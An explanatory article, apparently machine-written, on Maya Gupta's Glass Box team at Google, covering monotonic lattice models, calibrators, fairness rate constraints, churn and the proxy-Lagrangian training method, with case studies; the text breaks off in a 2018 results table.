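# Maya Gupta's Glass Box machine learning team at Google: its program and influence

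## What was Google's Glass Box team, and what was it trying to do?

Glass Box was a research and development team at Google, led by the electrical engineer Maya Gupta. It built machine-learning models whose behaviour people could specify before training and check afterwards. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A model with enough parameters can fit very well, but nobody can tell from reading the parameters how it will treat a case unlike the examples. Engineers call such a model a black box, and the team's name plays on the term.

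The team did two kinds of work. It built models with rules limiting how an output can respond to an input, so that, for example, higher mileage never raises a car's estimated price. It also trained classifiers, which sort cases into yes and no, to hit stated targets, such as accepting men and women at similar rates.

### Gupta and the team

Gupta studied electrical engineering and economics at Rice University and received a doctorate from Stanford in 2003. An undated biography from the Sloan Film Summit also lists work at Ricoh's California research lab, NATO's Undersea Research Center, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T Labs. By 2011 she was an associate professor of electrical engineering at the University of Washington. The university's *Elegance, engineering combine in Maya Gupta's high-end jigsaw puzzles* (2011) profiles her side business, Artifact Puzzles, which sold laser-cut wooden jigsaws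 online. She joined Google in 2012 and brought part of the research programme with her. In 2009 she and a co-author named Garcia had proposed lattice regression, the technique behind the team's best-known models.

No public source gives a founding date for Glass Box. A group at Google was working on the same kinds of problems by 2015, when Gupta was first author, with seven Google colleagues, of a long paper on models with guaranteed behaviour. By September 2017, she was running a team called Glass Box.

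It is just as unclear when, or whether, the team ended. Google Research's *Athena* page, which describes a large group of research teams, still had an entry for "Glassbox Learning" in June 2026, but this is weak evidence that the team still exists. The page is undated, its highlighted work comes from about 2022 and 2023, and Google lets such pages go out of date. For instance, Google Research's *Serena Lutong Wang* profile describes one of Gupta's co-authors as a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to the *Serena Wang* page of Amii, a Canadian AI institute, she finished that doctorate in 2024 and is now an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia.

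A February 2022 paper lists Gupta's affiliation as Google Research but gives a private email address for her. That might mean she was about to leave, though one of her three co-authors is listed the same way. She kept publishing with Google colleagues for a while, and is the last author of *Expected Pinball Loss for Quantile Regression and Inverse CDF Estimation* (Narayan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Port Townsend puzzle-maker produces wide range*, a Peninsula Daily News article from November 2025 or later, describes her as founder and owner of Artifact Puzzles in Port Townsend, Washington. No reliable source gives the date she left Google or reports whether anyone took over the team.

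### Monotonicity, shape constraints, rate constraints and churn

The most important term in the team's papers is monotonicity, which means that raising one input, with all others held fixed, never lowers the output (or never raises it, if the rule runs the other way). Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, use the example of a used car, whose estimated value should never increase with the distance driven. Formally, a function $f$ is monotonically increasing in input $d$ if $f(x_i) \ge f(x_j)$ for every pair of cases where $x_i[d] \ge x_j[d]$ and all the other inputs are equal. A car with high mileage may well be worth more than one with low mileage if it is newer or a better make, but the extra mileage itself must not raise the estimate. An ordinary flexible model can easily break this rule, because a small, noisy sample may happen to contain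 a few high-mileage cars that sold for a lot.

Monotonicity is one example of a shape constraint, a rule on the form of a learned function that holds for every possible input. Another is unimodality, where the output rises to a single peak and falls on every side of it. Zhao, Louidor and colleagues (2022), in *Global Optimization Networks*, mention the problem of choosing how many copies of a new book to print. A publisher loses sales by printing too few and loses money on unsold copies by printing too many. Someone who believes that there is one best print run, and that profits fall steadily on either side of it, can build that belief into the model and use data to estimate where the peak is.

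A rate constraint is a limit, imposed during training, on how often a classifier makes positive or negative decisions on a given dataset. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, start from the requirement that a classifier answer yes on at least 80% of $N$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} I\big[f(x_j;\theta)\ge 0\big] \ge 0.8$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $I$ equals 1 if the model's score for example $x_j$ is zero or higher, which counts as a yes, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of examples that get a yes. A college, for instance, might screen applications with a classifier and require its acceptance rate for men to be within ten percent of its rate for women. This is a loose version of statistical parity, the fairness goal that groups receive positive decisions at the same rate.

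Churn is the share of cases that a new model decides differently from the model it replaces. If an email provider retrains its spam filter and 20 messages in every 1,000 switch between the inbox and the spam folder, churn is 2%. Churn can be high even when the two filters are equally accurate, because they may make different mistakes. Cotter and his co-authors want low churn so that systems stay stable and engineers can measure the effect of a change. They also show that a limit on churn is a kind of rate constraint.

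Shape constraints and rate constraints give different assurances. A shape constraint covers every input, including inputs absent from the training data, whereas a rate constraint applies only to totals over a particular dataset, so a model that meets it there may miss it on later cases. Neither implies the other. For example, an admissions model might never penalise a higher test score and still accept one group at half the rate of another. Each shape constraint also typically involves only two or three parameters, so training can handle thousands of them with little computation, whereas a single rate constraint generally depends on every parameter in the model.

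The usual alternative to setting limits on a model's behaviour is to add a penalty for unwanted behaviour to the quantity that training minimises. Cotter and colleagues object that someone then has to pick a weight for each penalty, and the weights interact in ways that are hard to foresee. A limit has a fixed meaning, so requiring a classifier to catch 80% of the true positives in India means the same thing whether there is one such rule or a hundred. Limits do seem easier to use for this reason, although whoever asks for 80% learns only after training how much accuracy the model lost to meet it.

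### The 2017 talk

Gupta presented the programme in September 2017 at a symposium held by PAIR, Google's People + AI Research initiative. The record of the talk is *Maya Gupta on controlling machine learning*, a live-blogged post on Joho the Blog, whose writer warned readers to expect omissions and bad paraphrase. The post is a good source for the gist of the talk, but not for Gupta's exact wording.

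According to the blogger, she began with the training examples, which she likened to role models, and said that choosing them well is the best way to control what a model learns. She then explained flexibility using a model that recommends coffee shops from data on customers' happiness and their distance from the shop. A straight line fits the data crudely. A free curve fits better for nearby shops but goes wrong for distant ones. This does no harm in Tokyo, presumably because there is always a shop nearby, but in Montana the model would send people many miles for a coffee. A monotonic curve can still bend to fit the nearby shops, but it can never rate a shop higher for being farther away. She concluded that a good model needs the right examples and the right *kinds* of flexibility.

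She then turned to goals, which her team would write as constraints. A company might want a classifier to be as accurate in India as in the United States, or to accept students from both countries at the same rate. Someone might hand-label 100 examples, far too few to train on, and require the model to get about 95% of them right. The owner of a working system might want to improve it while changing fewer than 2% of its decisions. Engineers could combine all of these constraints in one model.

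The blogger summed up her attitude as "Just tell us what you want and we'll do it", but also noted an example in which fairness reduced accuracy somewhat and a concession that people can't always get everything they ask for. This approach leaves the customer to decide what counts as fair. Equal accuracy and equal acceptance rates are different goals, and a training method that can achieve either doesn't help the customer decide which is fairer.

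She also believed that the way to build tools for practitioners is to work next to them, and there is some evidence that this shaped the research. Cotter and his co-authors include "no worse off" among their fairness goals, a goal they had encountered in real problems but never seen in the machine-learning literature.

Gupta gave two caveats. First, to equalise results between men and women, engineers need data on who is a man and who is a woman, but they often can't get it for privacy reasons. She thought the research so far on meeting the fairness goals without such labels was messy, though making a model fairer by gender, where labels exist, may also make it fairer by race. Second, the method relies on categories, and some people don't fit any of them. She answered that getting the categories right usually also works well for people who straddle them. The blog gives no evidence for that,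 and it is the weakest point in the talk as reported. Work on the label problem continued, and the *Cotter, Andrew* page of ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists a 2020 paper by Wang, Gupta and others on fairness when group labels are unreliable.

Gupta called for "more work on the steering wheel", meaning controls that ordinary people can use, and told the audience to look out for software. The next month, *TensorFlow Lattice* (Gupta, Pfeifer and You, 2017) announced a free library for shape constraints. A library for rate constraints did not follow until February 2020, when Zaldivar (2020) introduced it on the developers' behalf in *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library*.

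### Building a readable model versus explaining an opaque one

Much research on opaque models is about explaining them after training. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, treats the difference between glass-box and explainable algorithms as part of the field's basic vocabulary, and Google had people working on both. A research scientist at Google Brain, another of the company's AI groups, told Stanford Law School in 2018 that her focus was interpretability for "already-trained models". TCAV, a Google tool of this kind, measures how much a concept the user chooses, such as gender, mattered to a model's classifications.

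Shape constraints let developers promise some things about how a model will behave before it is trained, while someone explaining a finished black box can report only how it behaved in the cases examined. In *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, Narayan and Zhao (2020) take the example of a law-school model that uses applicants' grades and their scores on the LSAT, the admissions test. They point out that with shape constraints, the school can tell applicants before training starts, "The learned function never penalizes higher GPA and higher LSAT scores."

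That promise can be made only when someone knows a true rule about a meaningful input. When Gupta and colleagues announced their library, they limited the claim to such problems, giving the example that a drive takes longer in heavier traffic, all else being equal. There is no similar rule for a single pixel in a photograph, whereas Google was already adapting TCAV to help doctors with medical images. So the two approaches mostly serve different problems.

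The team's models are also less transparent than its name suggests. Google Research says the team offers guarantees about how outputs relate to inputs, "without sacrificing accuracy". A rejected applicant who has such a guarantee knows that better grades could not have hurt her application, but not how much they would have helped or why she was rejected. Gupta and her co-authors saw no loss of accuracy in their case studies when monotonicity was a sensible assumption, but a fairness target can reduce accuracy, as Gupta acknowledged in the talk.

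Gupta also worked on at least one method for explaining black-box models. With Heinrich Jiang and others, she developed a "trust score" for judging whether to believe an individual prediction without access to the classifier's inner workings. The method first discards outlying training examples, then measures the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class and to the nearest of any other class. The score is the second distance divided by the first, so a high score means the case is much closer to the predicted class than to any other. Google's 2019 *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* lists this work among its interpretability tools, next to TCAV.

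### The collaborators

Most of the papers give only "Google" as an affiliation, so it is hard to tell who belonged to Glass Box and who only co-wrote papers with Gupta, its head. The evidence of membership is slightly better for Serena Wang and Taman Narayan, and the others are best described as co-authors. According to Google's profile of Wang, she joined in 2016 and worked with Gupta on controllable and interpretable systems. Narayan identified himself as part of the Google team that builds TensorFlow Lattice. Wang worked mainly on fairness, including the use of shape constraints to encode ethical rules such as not penalising good attributes. Narayan co-wrote work on rate constraints and later led work on predicting quantiles, such as the delivery time that nine in ten parcels will beat.

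Andrew Cotter was first author of the main paper on rate constraints and second author of the 2015 paper on monotonic models, which makes him the clearest link between the two lines of work. Jiang, who also worked on the trust score, co-wrote work on rate constraints and in 2022 led a paper on reducing churn by distillation, in which a new model learns partly from the old one's outputs. Harikrishna Narasimhan led papers on fairness in ranking and on training with very large numbers of constraints. Mahdi Milani Fard worked with Narasimhan and Gupta on a problem close to the opening theme of her talk, how much weight each training example should get. The *Maya R. Gupta* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, dates that paper to 2019.

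The remaining three worked mainly on lattices, the look-up tables from which the team built its shape-constrained models. Kevin Canini co-wrote the 2015 paper and most of the major extensions, including one on diminishing returns and one on making the tables faster to evaluate. Jan Pfeifer, a software engineer, co-wrote the 2015 paper and the announcement of TensorFlow Lattice. Seungil You, also a software engineer, was first author of the 2017 paper that stacked lattices into deep networks. He had moved to the Korean company Kakao Mobility by the time the rate-constraint paper came out in 2018.

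## How does a lattice model work, and how did Google use it?

A lattice is a look-up table whose entries give the model's output at points on a regular grid of inputs. For inputs between those points, the model interpolates by taking a weighted average of the nearest entries, much as students once did with the sine tables at the back of textbooks. In the team's models, a computer learns the entries from data, subject to rules that people set.

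### Lattice regression

Gupta first worked on lattices for tasks such as colour printing. A computer sends a printer amounts of red, green and blue, but the colour that appears on paper also depends on the printer, so software must work out which signal will produce the desired colour. It must do this for millions of pixels in close to real time, and looking up the signal in a table is fast. To build the table, engineers print a page of colour patches, measure the results and work backwards from the measured colours to the signals.

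The standard method was to fit a smooth function to the measurements and fill the table with its values at the grid points. In *Lattice Regression* (2009), Garcia and Gupta objected that the printer uses values interpolated from the table, not the smooth function itself, and that interpolation adds its own errors. Their method, lattice regression, chooses all the table entries together to bring the interpolated outputs as close as possible to the measurements, while penalising large jumps between neighbouring entries.

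They trained on 918 colour patches and tested on 918 new ones. On an HP inkjet, the best version of lattice regression had a mean colour error of 2.07, a quarter less than the 2.76 of the strongest two-step method. On a Samsung laser printer, the mean error fell by about a tenth, from 4.54 to 4.08, though the worst error grew. To their surprise, lattice regression also beat the smooth function used directly, without a table. They thought this was probably because the smooth function sometimes gave extreme values, whereas an interpolated value always stays within the range of the entries around it.

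*Optimized Regression for Efficient Function Evaluation*, a 2012 follow-up with Raman Arora, also used the method to sharpen images from omnidirectional cameras. These early tables had two to four inputs and fine grids, with 17 points per input in one case. At Google, Gupta instead used tables with 5 to 16 inputs and usually only two points per input.

### A two-input example

The main account of the Google models is the 2015 paper on monotonic look-up tables, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2016. One of its problems was to decide whether two business listings describe the same business. A toy version needs only two inputs, each running from 0 to 1. Let $x_1$ be the similarity of the two names and $x_2$ the similarity of the two street addresses. The smallest possible table has one entry for each corner of the square:

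$$f(0,0)=0,\quad f(1,0)=0.4,\quad f(0,1)=0.6,\quad f(1,1)=1$$

So a pair with identical names and completely different streets scores 0.4. For points between the corners, the model weights each entry by how close the point is to that corner. Writing $\theta_{10}$ for the entry at $(1,0)$, and so on, the formula is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = (1-x_1)(1-x_2)\,\theta_{00} + x_1(1-x_2)\,\theta_{10} + (1-x_1)x_2\,\theta_{01} + x_1x_2\,\theta_{11}$$

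At the point $(0.5, 0.25)$, the four weights are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, which add up to 1. The output is $0.375\times 0 + 0.375\times 0.4 + 0.125\times 0.6 + 0.125\times 1 = 0.35$. In documentation for the team's software, the developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, compare the entries to poles of different heights with a cloth pulled tight over them.

In this example the cloth is flat because a better name match adds the same amount to the score however well the streets match, but it doesn't have to be flat. If $\theta_{10}$ and $\theta_{01}$ were both 0.1, a pair would score highly only when both the name and the street matched, which no weighted sum of the two inputs can achieve. Matching real listings requires this kind of interaction because a pizza place may have closed and another opened at the same address, and two Starbucks cafes may face each other across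 a London street.

With more inputs the formula has more terms but the same form:

$$f(x) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th table entry and $\phi_k(x)$ is its weight at the point $x$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The output can curve as the inputs change, but it is always a weighted sum of the table entries, which makes the rules easy to enforce.

### Checking and training a monotonic lattice

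Suppose that a better name match must never lower the score. There are infinitely many points where the model could break this rule, but an engineer has to check only the corners. With $x_2$ held fixed, the slope of the function in $x_1$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = (1-x_2)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}) + x_2(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$$

This is a weighted average of the rise along the bottom edge of the square and the rise along the top edge. The weights are never negative, so if neither edge falls, the function can't fall anywhere between them. In the example, both edges rise by 0.4. If $\theta_{11}$ were 0.5 instead of 1, the top edge would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and a better name match would lower the score whenever $x_2$ was above 0.8.

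The corner test is necessary as well as sufficient, because the corners are themselves possible inputs. It therefore accepts every monotonic function that the table can represent and rejects all others. A cruder test is to write the function as a polynomial and require every coefficient to be positive, which guarantees monotonicity but also rules out many monotonic functions.

To train the model, Gupta and colleagues solve

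$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad A\theta \le 0$$

$\ell$ measures the error on training example $i$, whose correct answer is $y_i$. $R$ is a penalty that makes the surface flatter, straighter or less twisted, depending on which version the engineer picks. Each row of $A$ requires the first of two neighbouring entries to be no larger than the second. The problem is convex, so training can't get trapped in a solution that is better only than those nearby.

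The algorithm picks an example at random and adjusts the table's entries to reduce the error on it. If an adjustment would push an entry past its neighbour, the algorithm makes only the part of it that keeps the rule, so the table obeys the rules throughout training. According to The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, the later public version of the software makes the full adjustment and then moves the entries back within the limits.

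A large table needs many comparisons. One Google model had 16 inputs, 15 of them monotonic, which gives 491,520 pairs of neighbours to compare. Gupta and colleagues found that training generally ran at least ten times faster without the constraints.

### Calibrators

The output of a table with only two grid points per input changes at a steady rate as any one input rises, but an extra kilometre usually matters more when two places are close together than when they are already far apart. More grid points would let the function bend but would make the table much bigger. Gupta and colleagues instead gave each input a calibrator, a learned one-dimensional function that rescales the input before it enters the lattice. For a numerical input, the calibrator is a chain of straight segments. The engineer fixes where the segments join, and training sets the height of each join. If neither the calibrator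 nor the lattice ever falls as its input rises, the whole model can't fall either.

Their ad-query model shows how much calibrators can reduce a model's size. It used five inputs to score how well an advertisement matched a web search. Without calibrators, the best table had four points per input, or $4^5 = 1{,}024$ entries. With calibrators, two points per input were enough, so the model needed 32 table entries and five values for each of the five calibrators, or 57 numbers in total. The smaller model got 78.7% of test cases right and the larger one 78.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues expected the smaller model to cope better with noisy or changing data, but they reported no test of this.

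Calibrators also turn categories into numbers. The business-matching model learned a number for each of 14 regions, and a calibrator can learn one for missing data too. Someone who knows only part of the correct order of the categories can specify just that part. In a restaurant-search example, Milani Fard (2020) requires that a "$$" restaurant never score below an otherwise identical "$" one, and the model learns from the data where to place the more expensive categories.

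The drawback of training a lattice and its calibrators together is that the problem is no longer convex, so the result is not guaranteed to be the best possible. Gupta and colleagues got good results from a single starting point, but in some cases accuracy depended heavily on the size of the training steps.

### Size and speed

A table with two points per input has $2^D$ entries for $D$ inputs. Ten inputs need 1,024 entries, twenty need about a million, and thirty need more than a billion. Gupta and colleagues could handle a few million entries on one machine, so they put the limit at not much more than 20 inputs. When they announced the public library in 2017, they were more cautious, recommending a single lattice for 2 to 10 inputs and an ensemble, which averages several smaller lattices, for 10 or more.

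Evaluation time is also a problem. The example uses multilinear interpolation, which needs every corner of the grid cell, so the work roughly doubles with each new input. The team often used simplex interpolation instead, a method from colour printing that needs only $D+1$ corners. It sorts the inputs from largest to smallest, starts at the corner where every input is 0, and switches the inputs to 1 one at a time in that order. For the point $(0.5, 0.25)$, the corners are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Their weights are the gaps between successive values in the list 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0, which are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the output is $0.25\times 0.4 + 0.25\times 1 = 0.35$. The two methods agree here because the surface is flat. On a curved surface they generally differ somewhat.

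On a single 3.5 GHz processor, simplex interpolation was three times as fast as multilinear interpolation for six inputs. For twenty inputs, it was roughly 15,000 times as fast, taking 750 nanoseconds while multilinear interpolation took about 12 milliseconds. The same comparisons between neighbouring corners guarantee monotonicity for both methods.

Simplex interpolation builds the surface out of flat pieces, so the model can bend more easily in some directions than others. Gupta and colleagues reduced this problem by defining every input so that higher values raise the output. In business matching, switching to simplex interpolation lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 81.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

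### Four case studies

Gupta and colleagues tested the models on five problems at Google. On four, they compared a lattice with a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. A random forest is flexible and does well on many benchmarks, but it can't guarantee monotonicity.

| Problem | Training / test examples | Inputs | Lattice | Random forest | Linear model |
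|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business matching | 8,000 / 4,000 | 9 | 81.9% | 81.2% | 66.6% |
| Ad-query scoring | 235,996 / 58,224 | 5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Page-element rendering | 20,000 / 2,500 | 16 | 63.0% | 61.3% | 54.6% |
| Fusing two pipelines (gain over the first pipeline) | 1.6 million / 390,000 | 12 | +9.7% | +9.3% | +8.5% |

Business matching gives the best evidence that the constraints themselves help. Expert raters had labelled each pair of listings, and most of the pairs were hard cases. The model had to be monotonic in seven of its nine inputs. When Gupta and colleagues removed those constraints and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.4%. The difference was only 20 of the 4,000 test pairs, but it was statistically significant. They concluded that, with so little training data, the constraints were stopping the model from learning noise.

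In ad-query scoring, the lattice and the random forest performed almost equally well. Boosted stumps, a model that adds up hundreds of one-question decision trees, scored 75.4%. Because its output moves in steps, it gave many ads exactly the same score, which is a serious fault in a system that has to rank them.

The rendering model determined whether to show a particular element on a web page. It had 65,536 table entries and only 20,000 training examples, so it could easily have overfitted, yet it beat the random forest by a statistically significant margin. Gupta and colleagues credited the constraints, though they didn't run the model without them. The scores in this row are low because almost all the cases in the dataset were known to be difficult.

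In the fusion problem, two existing systems each estimated which of seven categories a user belonged to, and a lattice combined their estimates. The lattice had no constraints, so the results don't show whether monotonicity helps. It was trained on older data and tested on the newest, which is closer to real use than a random split. The second system alone was 6.5% more accurate than the first, and a plain average of the two was 7.4% more accurate, so simpler methods achieved most of the lattice's 9.7% gain.

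Overall, the lattices matched random forests on these problems while also guaranteeing monotonicity, which random forests did not. This was a substantial result at the time. Apart from linear models, Gupta and colleagues found no earlier method with guaranteed monotonicity that had been tested on more than 11 inputs or 100,000 examples. However, they did not compare their lattices with neural networks, and the only boosted trees they tried were boosted stumps.

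### YouTube video ranking

The fifth and largest problem was to choose what a YouTube user should watch next. For each pair of a watched video and a candidate, the model received twelve inputs, such as how often people had watched both in the same session. The output had to be monotonic in every input. The table had three points per input, for a total of 531,441 entries. The model used fixed rescaling instead of learned calibrators.

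The training data came from clicks on YouTube's existing suggestions. If a user clicked the third video in the list, Gupta and colleagues inferred that the user preferred it to the second. They relied on eye-tracking research showing that people usually look at one or more results above the one they click. To limit churn, they built half of the dataset from pairs in which the clicked video was preferred to one that the existing system had ranked ten places lower. They trained on 400 million pairs and tested on another 25 million.

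On the logged clicks, a model without the constraints was about 0.5% better at picking the preferred video of each pair. In live experiments, however, the models with constraints did better on YouTube's actual measures of user engagement.

Gupta and colleagues attributed the reversal to how the clicks were collected. Users can click only on videos the old system has ranked near the top, so the logs cover a small part of the range of videos the new model must rank. An unconstrained model can gain accuracy on those familiar cases by behaving strangely on the rest, and a test on logged clicks won't reveal the problem. The constraints prevent the model from doing worse on rare cases to gain accuracy on familiar ones.

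This account is plausible and fits another of their results. Accuracy on the click data barely improved between 10 million and 400 million training pairs, because the clicks were so tightly clustered. But they reported no experiment that tested the explanation directly, such as showing some users randomly chosen videos. They also published no figures from the live tests, so outsiders don't know how large the improvement was, how many users took part or which measures of engagement improved.

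A constraint could also be a rule of thumb or a policy choice. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that a video's popularity is normally a good sign but that a hugely popular video eventually goes stale. They also suggested using monotonicity to set policy. Users may click on familiar videos even though they want fresh ones in the long run, so a company could require that freshness never count against a video, even if users click on fresh videos less.

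### Evidence of deployment

The case studies show how well the models performed on Google's data, but not whether Google put them into products. Gupta and colleagues reported live tests of a lattice only for YouTube. For the ad problem, they described live experiments on boosted stumps, whose scores fluctuated with noise in the inputs. They wrote that the business-matching function also ranked possible matches "in actual usage", which suggests that Google was running some version of it, though not necessarily the lattice in the experiment.

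Firmer evidence came from *MLIR* (2020), a paper on a toolkit that began at Google for building compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor. The paper reports that a lattice regression system was in use in applications with "multiple millions of users", so its speed was critical. A new compiler for the system took three person-months to develop and made a production model up to eight times faster. In November 2020, The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog published a plot of the output of a real lattice model "used within Google", with one monotonic input and one unconstrained input.

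Zhang, Canini and colleagues reported in *Fast Linear Interpolation* (2021) that similar compiler techniques made "real-world" lattice models with several layers run 5 to 10 times faster. "Real-world" could mean models used in live products or just models trained on real data. The MLIR developers' statement is clearer. It is good evidence that lattices were serving many people by 2020, though the developers did not name the applications.

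## How did the team train models to meet fairness and other targets?

A monotonic lattice controls how a model responds to each input, but many practical targets concern totals, such as how many women a classifier accepts or how many true matches it finds in India. The team's general method for such targets began with *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (Goh, Cotter and colleagues, 2016), which Gupta co-wrote. The paper showed that many seemingly unrelated goals can be expressed in terms of how often a classifier makes a positive prediction on particular sets of examples.

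### Goals as decision rates

Write $p(D)$ for the share of a dataset $D$ that gets a yes. Let $A$ and $B$ be two groups of people, and let a plus sign pick out the examples whose correct answer is yes, so that $A^+$ might be the loan applicants in group $A$ who would repay. Four common goals then look like this:

| Goal | Limit on decision rates |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity, with some slack | $p(A) \ge 0.8\,p(B)$ |
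| Equal opportunity, with some slack | $p(A^+) \ge 0.8\,p(B^+)$ |
| Recall of at least 90% | $p(D^+) \ge 0.9$ |
| Churn of at most 2% | $N_{\text{no}}\,p(D_{\text{no}}) + N_{\text{yes}}\,(1-p(D_{\text{yes}})) \le 0.02\,N$ |

Equal opportunity means that people who merit a yes receive it at the same rate in every group. Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive. In the last row, $D_{\text{no}}$ and $D_{\text{yes}}$ are the examples that the old model rejected and accepted, and each $N$ is a number of examples, so the left side counts the decisions that change. The factor of 0.8 comes from a US legal rule that certain decisions must favour one group at least 80% as often as another.

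Each limit can apply to a different dataset. Statistical parity and churn don't depend on the correct answers, so engineers can apply those limits to large unlabelled datasets.

### Why churn makes testing expensive

If engineers reuse one test set for every comparison between two models, the models they choose gradually overfit it. Goh and colleagues recommend drawing a fresh sample for each comparison and paying people to label only the examples on which the two models disagree, so the labeling cost depends on churn, the proportion of such examples.

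Suppose the current model is 70% accurate and its proposed replacement is 75% accurate. In the best case, they disagree on 5% of examples and the new model is right on all of them. The engineers then need only a dozen or so labels to establish with 95% confidence that the new model is better. In the worst case, the new model corrects the old one on 30% of examples and introduces errors on another 25%, so they disagree on 55%. The new model is right in just over half of those disagreements, and the engineers need close to 1,000 labels to reach the same conclusion.

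### The 2016 experiments

Goh and colleagues first tested their method on 1994 US census data, using 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing. The classifier had to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. About six times as many men as women in the data earned that much, so an ordinary classifier gives men far more positive predictions. The researchers capped the ratio of men's rate of positive predictions to women's and compared the results with those of a 2015 method by Zafar and co-authors, which limits the covariance between a person's sex and the model's score.

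The new method was more accurate than the older one at every level of fairness, though by at most about 0.5%, and it reached levels of fairness that the older one could not. It was also easier to control, because users set the ratio directly instead of choosing a limit on covariance, which has no obvious meaning to them.

The other experiment used a Google problem, deciding whether to show a user a particular interface element. The new model had to be accurate, match the recall of the model already in use and change few of its decisions (low churn). Google had suitable data for each goal: 131,840 hand-labelled examples that engineers had picked as useful for training, 53,877 labelled examples drawn at random, and 68,892 unlabelled examples for measuring churn. The researchers trained the comparison model without constraints, then shifted its threshold to reach the required recall.

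At every churn target the team tried, the constrained model had lower churn and better accuracy than the comparison model. They published these results only as curves. With the version of the classifier that makes random decisions near the threshold, churn matched the target almost exactly on the training data but less closely on the held-out fifth of the data. They suspected overfitting because the model had about 30,000 parameters.

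### Why counts are hard to train on

The team preferred limits to weighted penalties mainly because a limit means the same thing no matter how many others there are. Goh and colleagues also discuss embarrassing mistakes that must not happen again. Engineers usually give such an example extra weight in training, but too little weight doesn't fix the mistake, too much distorts decisions on similar cases, and the right amount changes as they add data. Requiring the model to get a given share of such examples right is simpler, though if the set of examples is too demanding, there may be no model that meets the requirement.

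However, limits on decision rates don't fit gradient descent, the standard way to train a model. Gradient descent repeatedly works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, then makes that change. But a decision rate depends on a count, which most small changes don't affect. If a loan applicant has a score of −0.3 and the threshold is 0, raising the score to −0.2 brings the applicant closer to approval, but the number of approvals stays the same. The gradient of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the count jumps at the threshold.

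One fix is to replace the count with a function that changes gradually, commonly the hinge, which grows steadily as a score moves further onto the wrong side. But the hinge has no maximum, so one very bad score can count as much as ten slightly bad ones, and a model that satisfies the hinge version of a limit may be far from the real limit. The 2016 method used a function with a maximum, but worked only for linear classifiers and was slow with more than a handful of constraints.

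### The proxy-Lagrangian

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, set out a method for more flexible models. It builds on Lagrange multipliers, the textbook technique for optimising under constraints. Let $g_0(\theta)$ be the model's error and let $g_i(\theta)$ be the amount by which it misses target $i$, which is zero or negative when the model meets the target. With $m$ constraints, the Lagrangian is

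$$\mathcal{L} = g_0(\theta) + \lambda_1 g_1(\theta) + \lambda_2 g_2(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_m g_m(\theta)$$

Training works like a game in which a model player adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this total smaller, while a penalty player adjusts the multipliers $\lambda_i$, which can't be negative, to make it larger. Whenever the model misses a target, the penalty for missing it grows. The multipliers are penalty weights that the algorithm finds, so no one has to pick them by hand.

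If the error and the constraints are convex, the game settles at the best model that meets the targets. For neural networks and other non-convex models, it may never settle. Suppose the target is 80% recall and there are only two possible models. Model A has 10% error and 70% recall, and model B has 20% error and 90% recall. When the multiplier is below 0.5, A has the lower total, but it misses the target, so the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 0.5, B has the lower total, but it exceeds the target, so the multiplier falls. Training swings back and forth between the two. A classifier that tosses a coin for each case to choose between A and B averages 15% error and exactly 80% recall, so it meets the target with less error than B.

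That leaves the missing gradient. Seungil You asked whether only the model player needed the gradual substitute, and the method follows from that idea. The model player needs gradients, but the penalty player only has to know whether the model is meeting each target, which a simple count can establish. The two players therefore get different formulas:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \lambda_0\, g_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, \tilde{g}_i(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta)$$

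Here $\tilde{g}_i$ is the hinge substitute, or proxy, for constraint $i$, and the weights $\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_m$ add up to 1. The model player takes a small step to reduce $\mathcal{L}_\theta$. The penalty player then counts the model's real decisions, rather than using the hinge, and moves weight towards the constraints that the model is breaking. When the model meets them all with room to spare, weight moves back to $\lambda_0$ and training concentrates on accuracy.

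During training the computer saves copies of the model, perhaps 100 of them. The final classifier picks one of these copies at random for each new case. The computer chooses the probabilities by solving a linear program that minimises average error subject to the $m$ limits. The probabilities must also add up to 1, which makes $m+1$ conditions. Such a program has a best solution with no more non-zero entries than conditions, so the classifier needs at most $m+1$ of the saved copies.

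Cotter and colleagues proved that the mixture nearly meets the true constraints on average, and that its error is close to that of the best model satisfying the stricter proxy constraints. For non-convex models, the proof requires a procedure that can find a nearly optimal model at each step. Ordinary gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do this, so for neural networks the support for the method comes from experiments.

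### Results in 2018

One of those experiments used the census data again, with a linear model and an equal-opportunity target for women, men, Black people and white people. Among people who earned more than $50,000, each group's rate of positive predictions had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives the results on test data for the two groups that missed the target without constraints.

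| Training method | Error | Women's rate / overall | Black people's rate / overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
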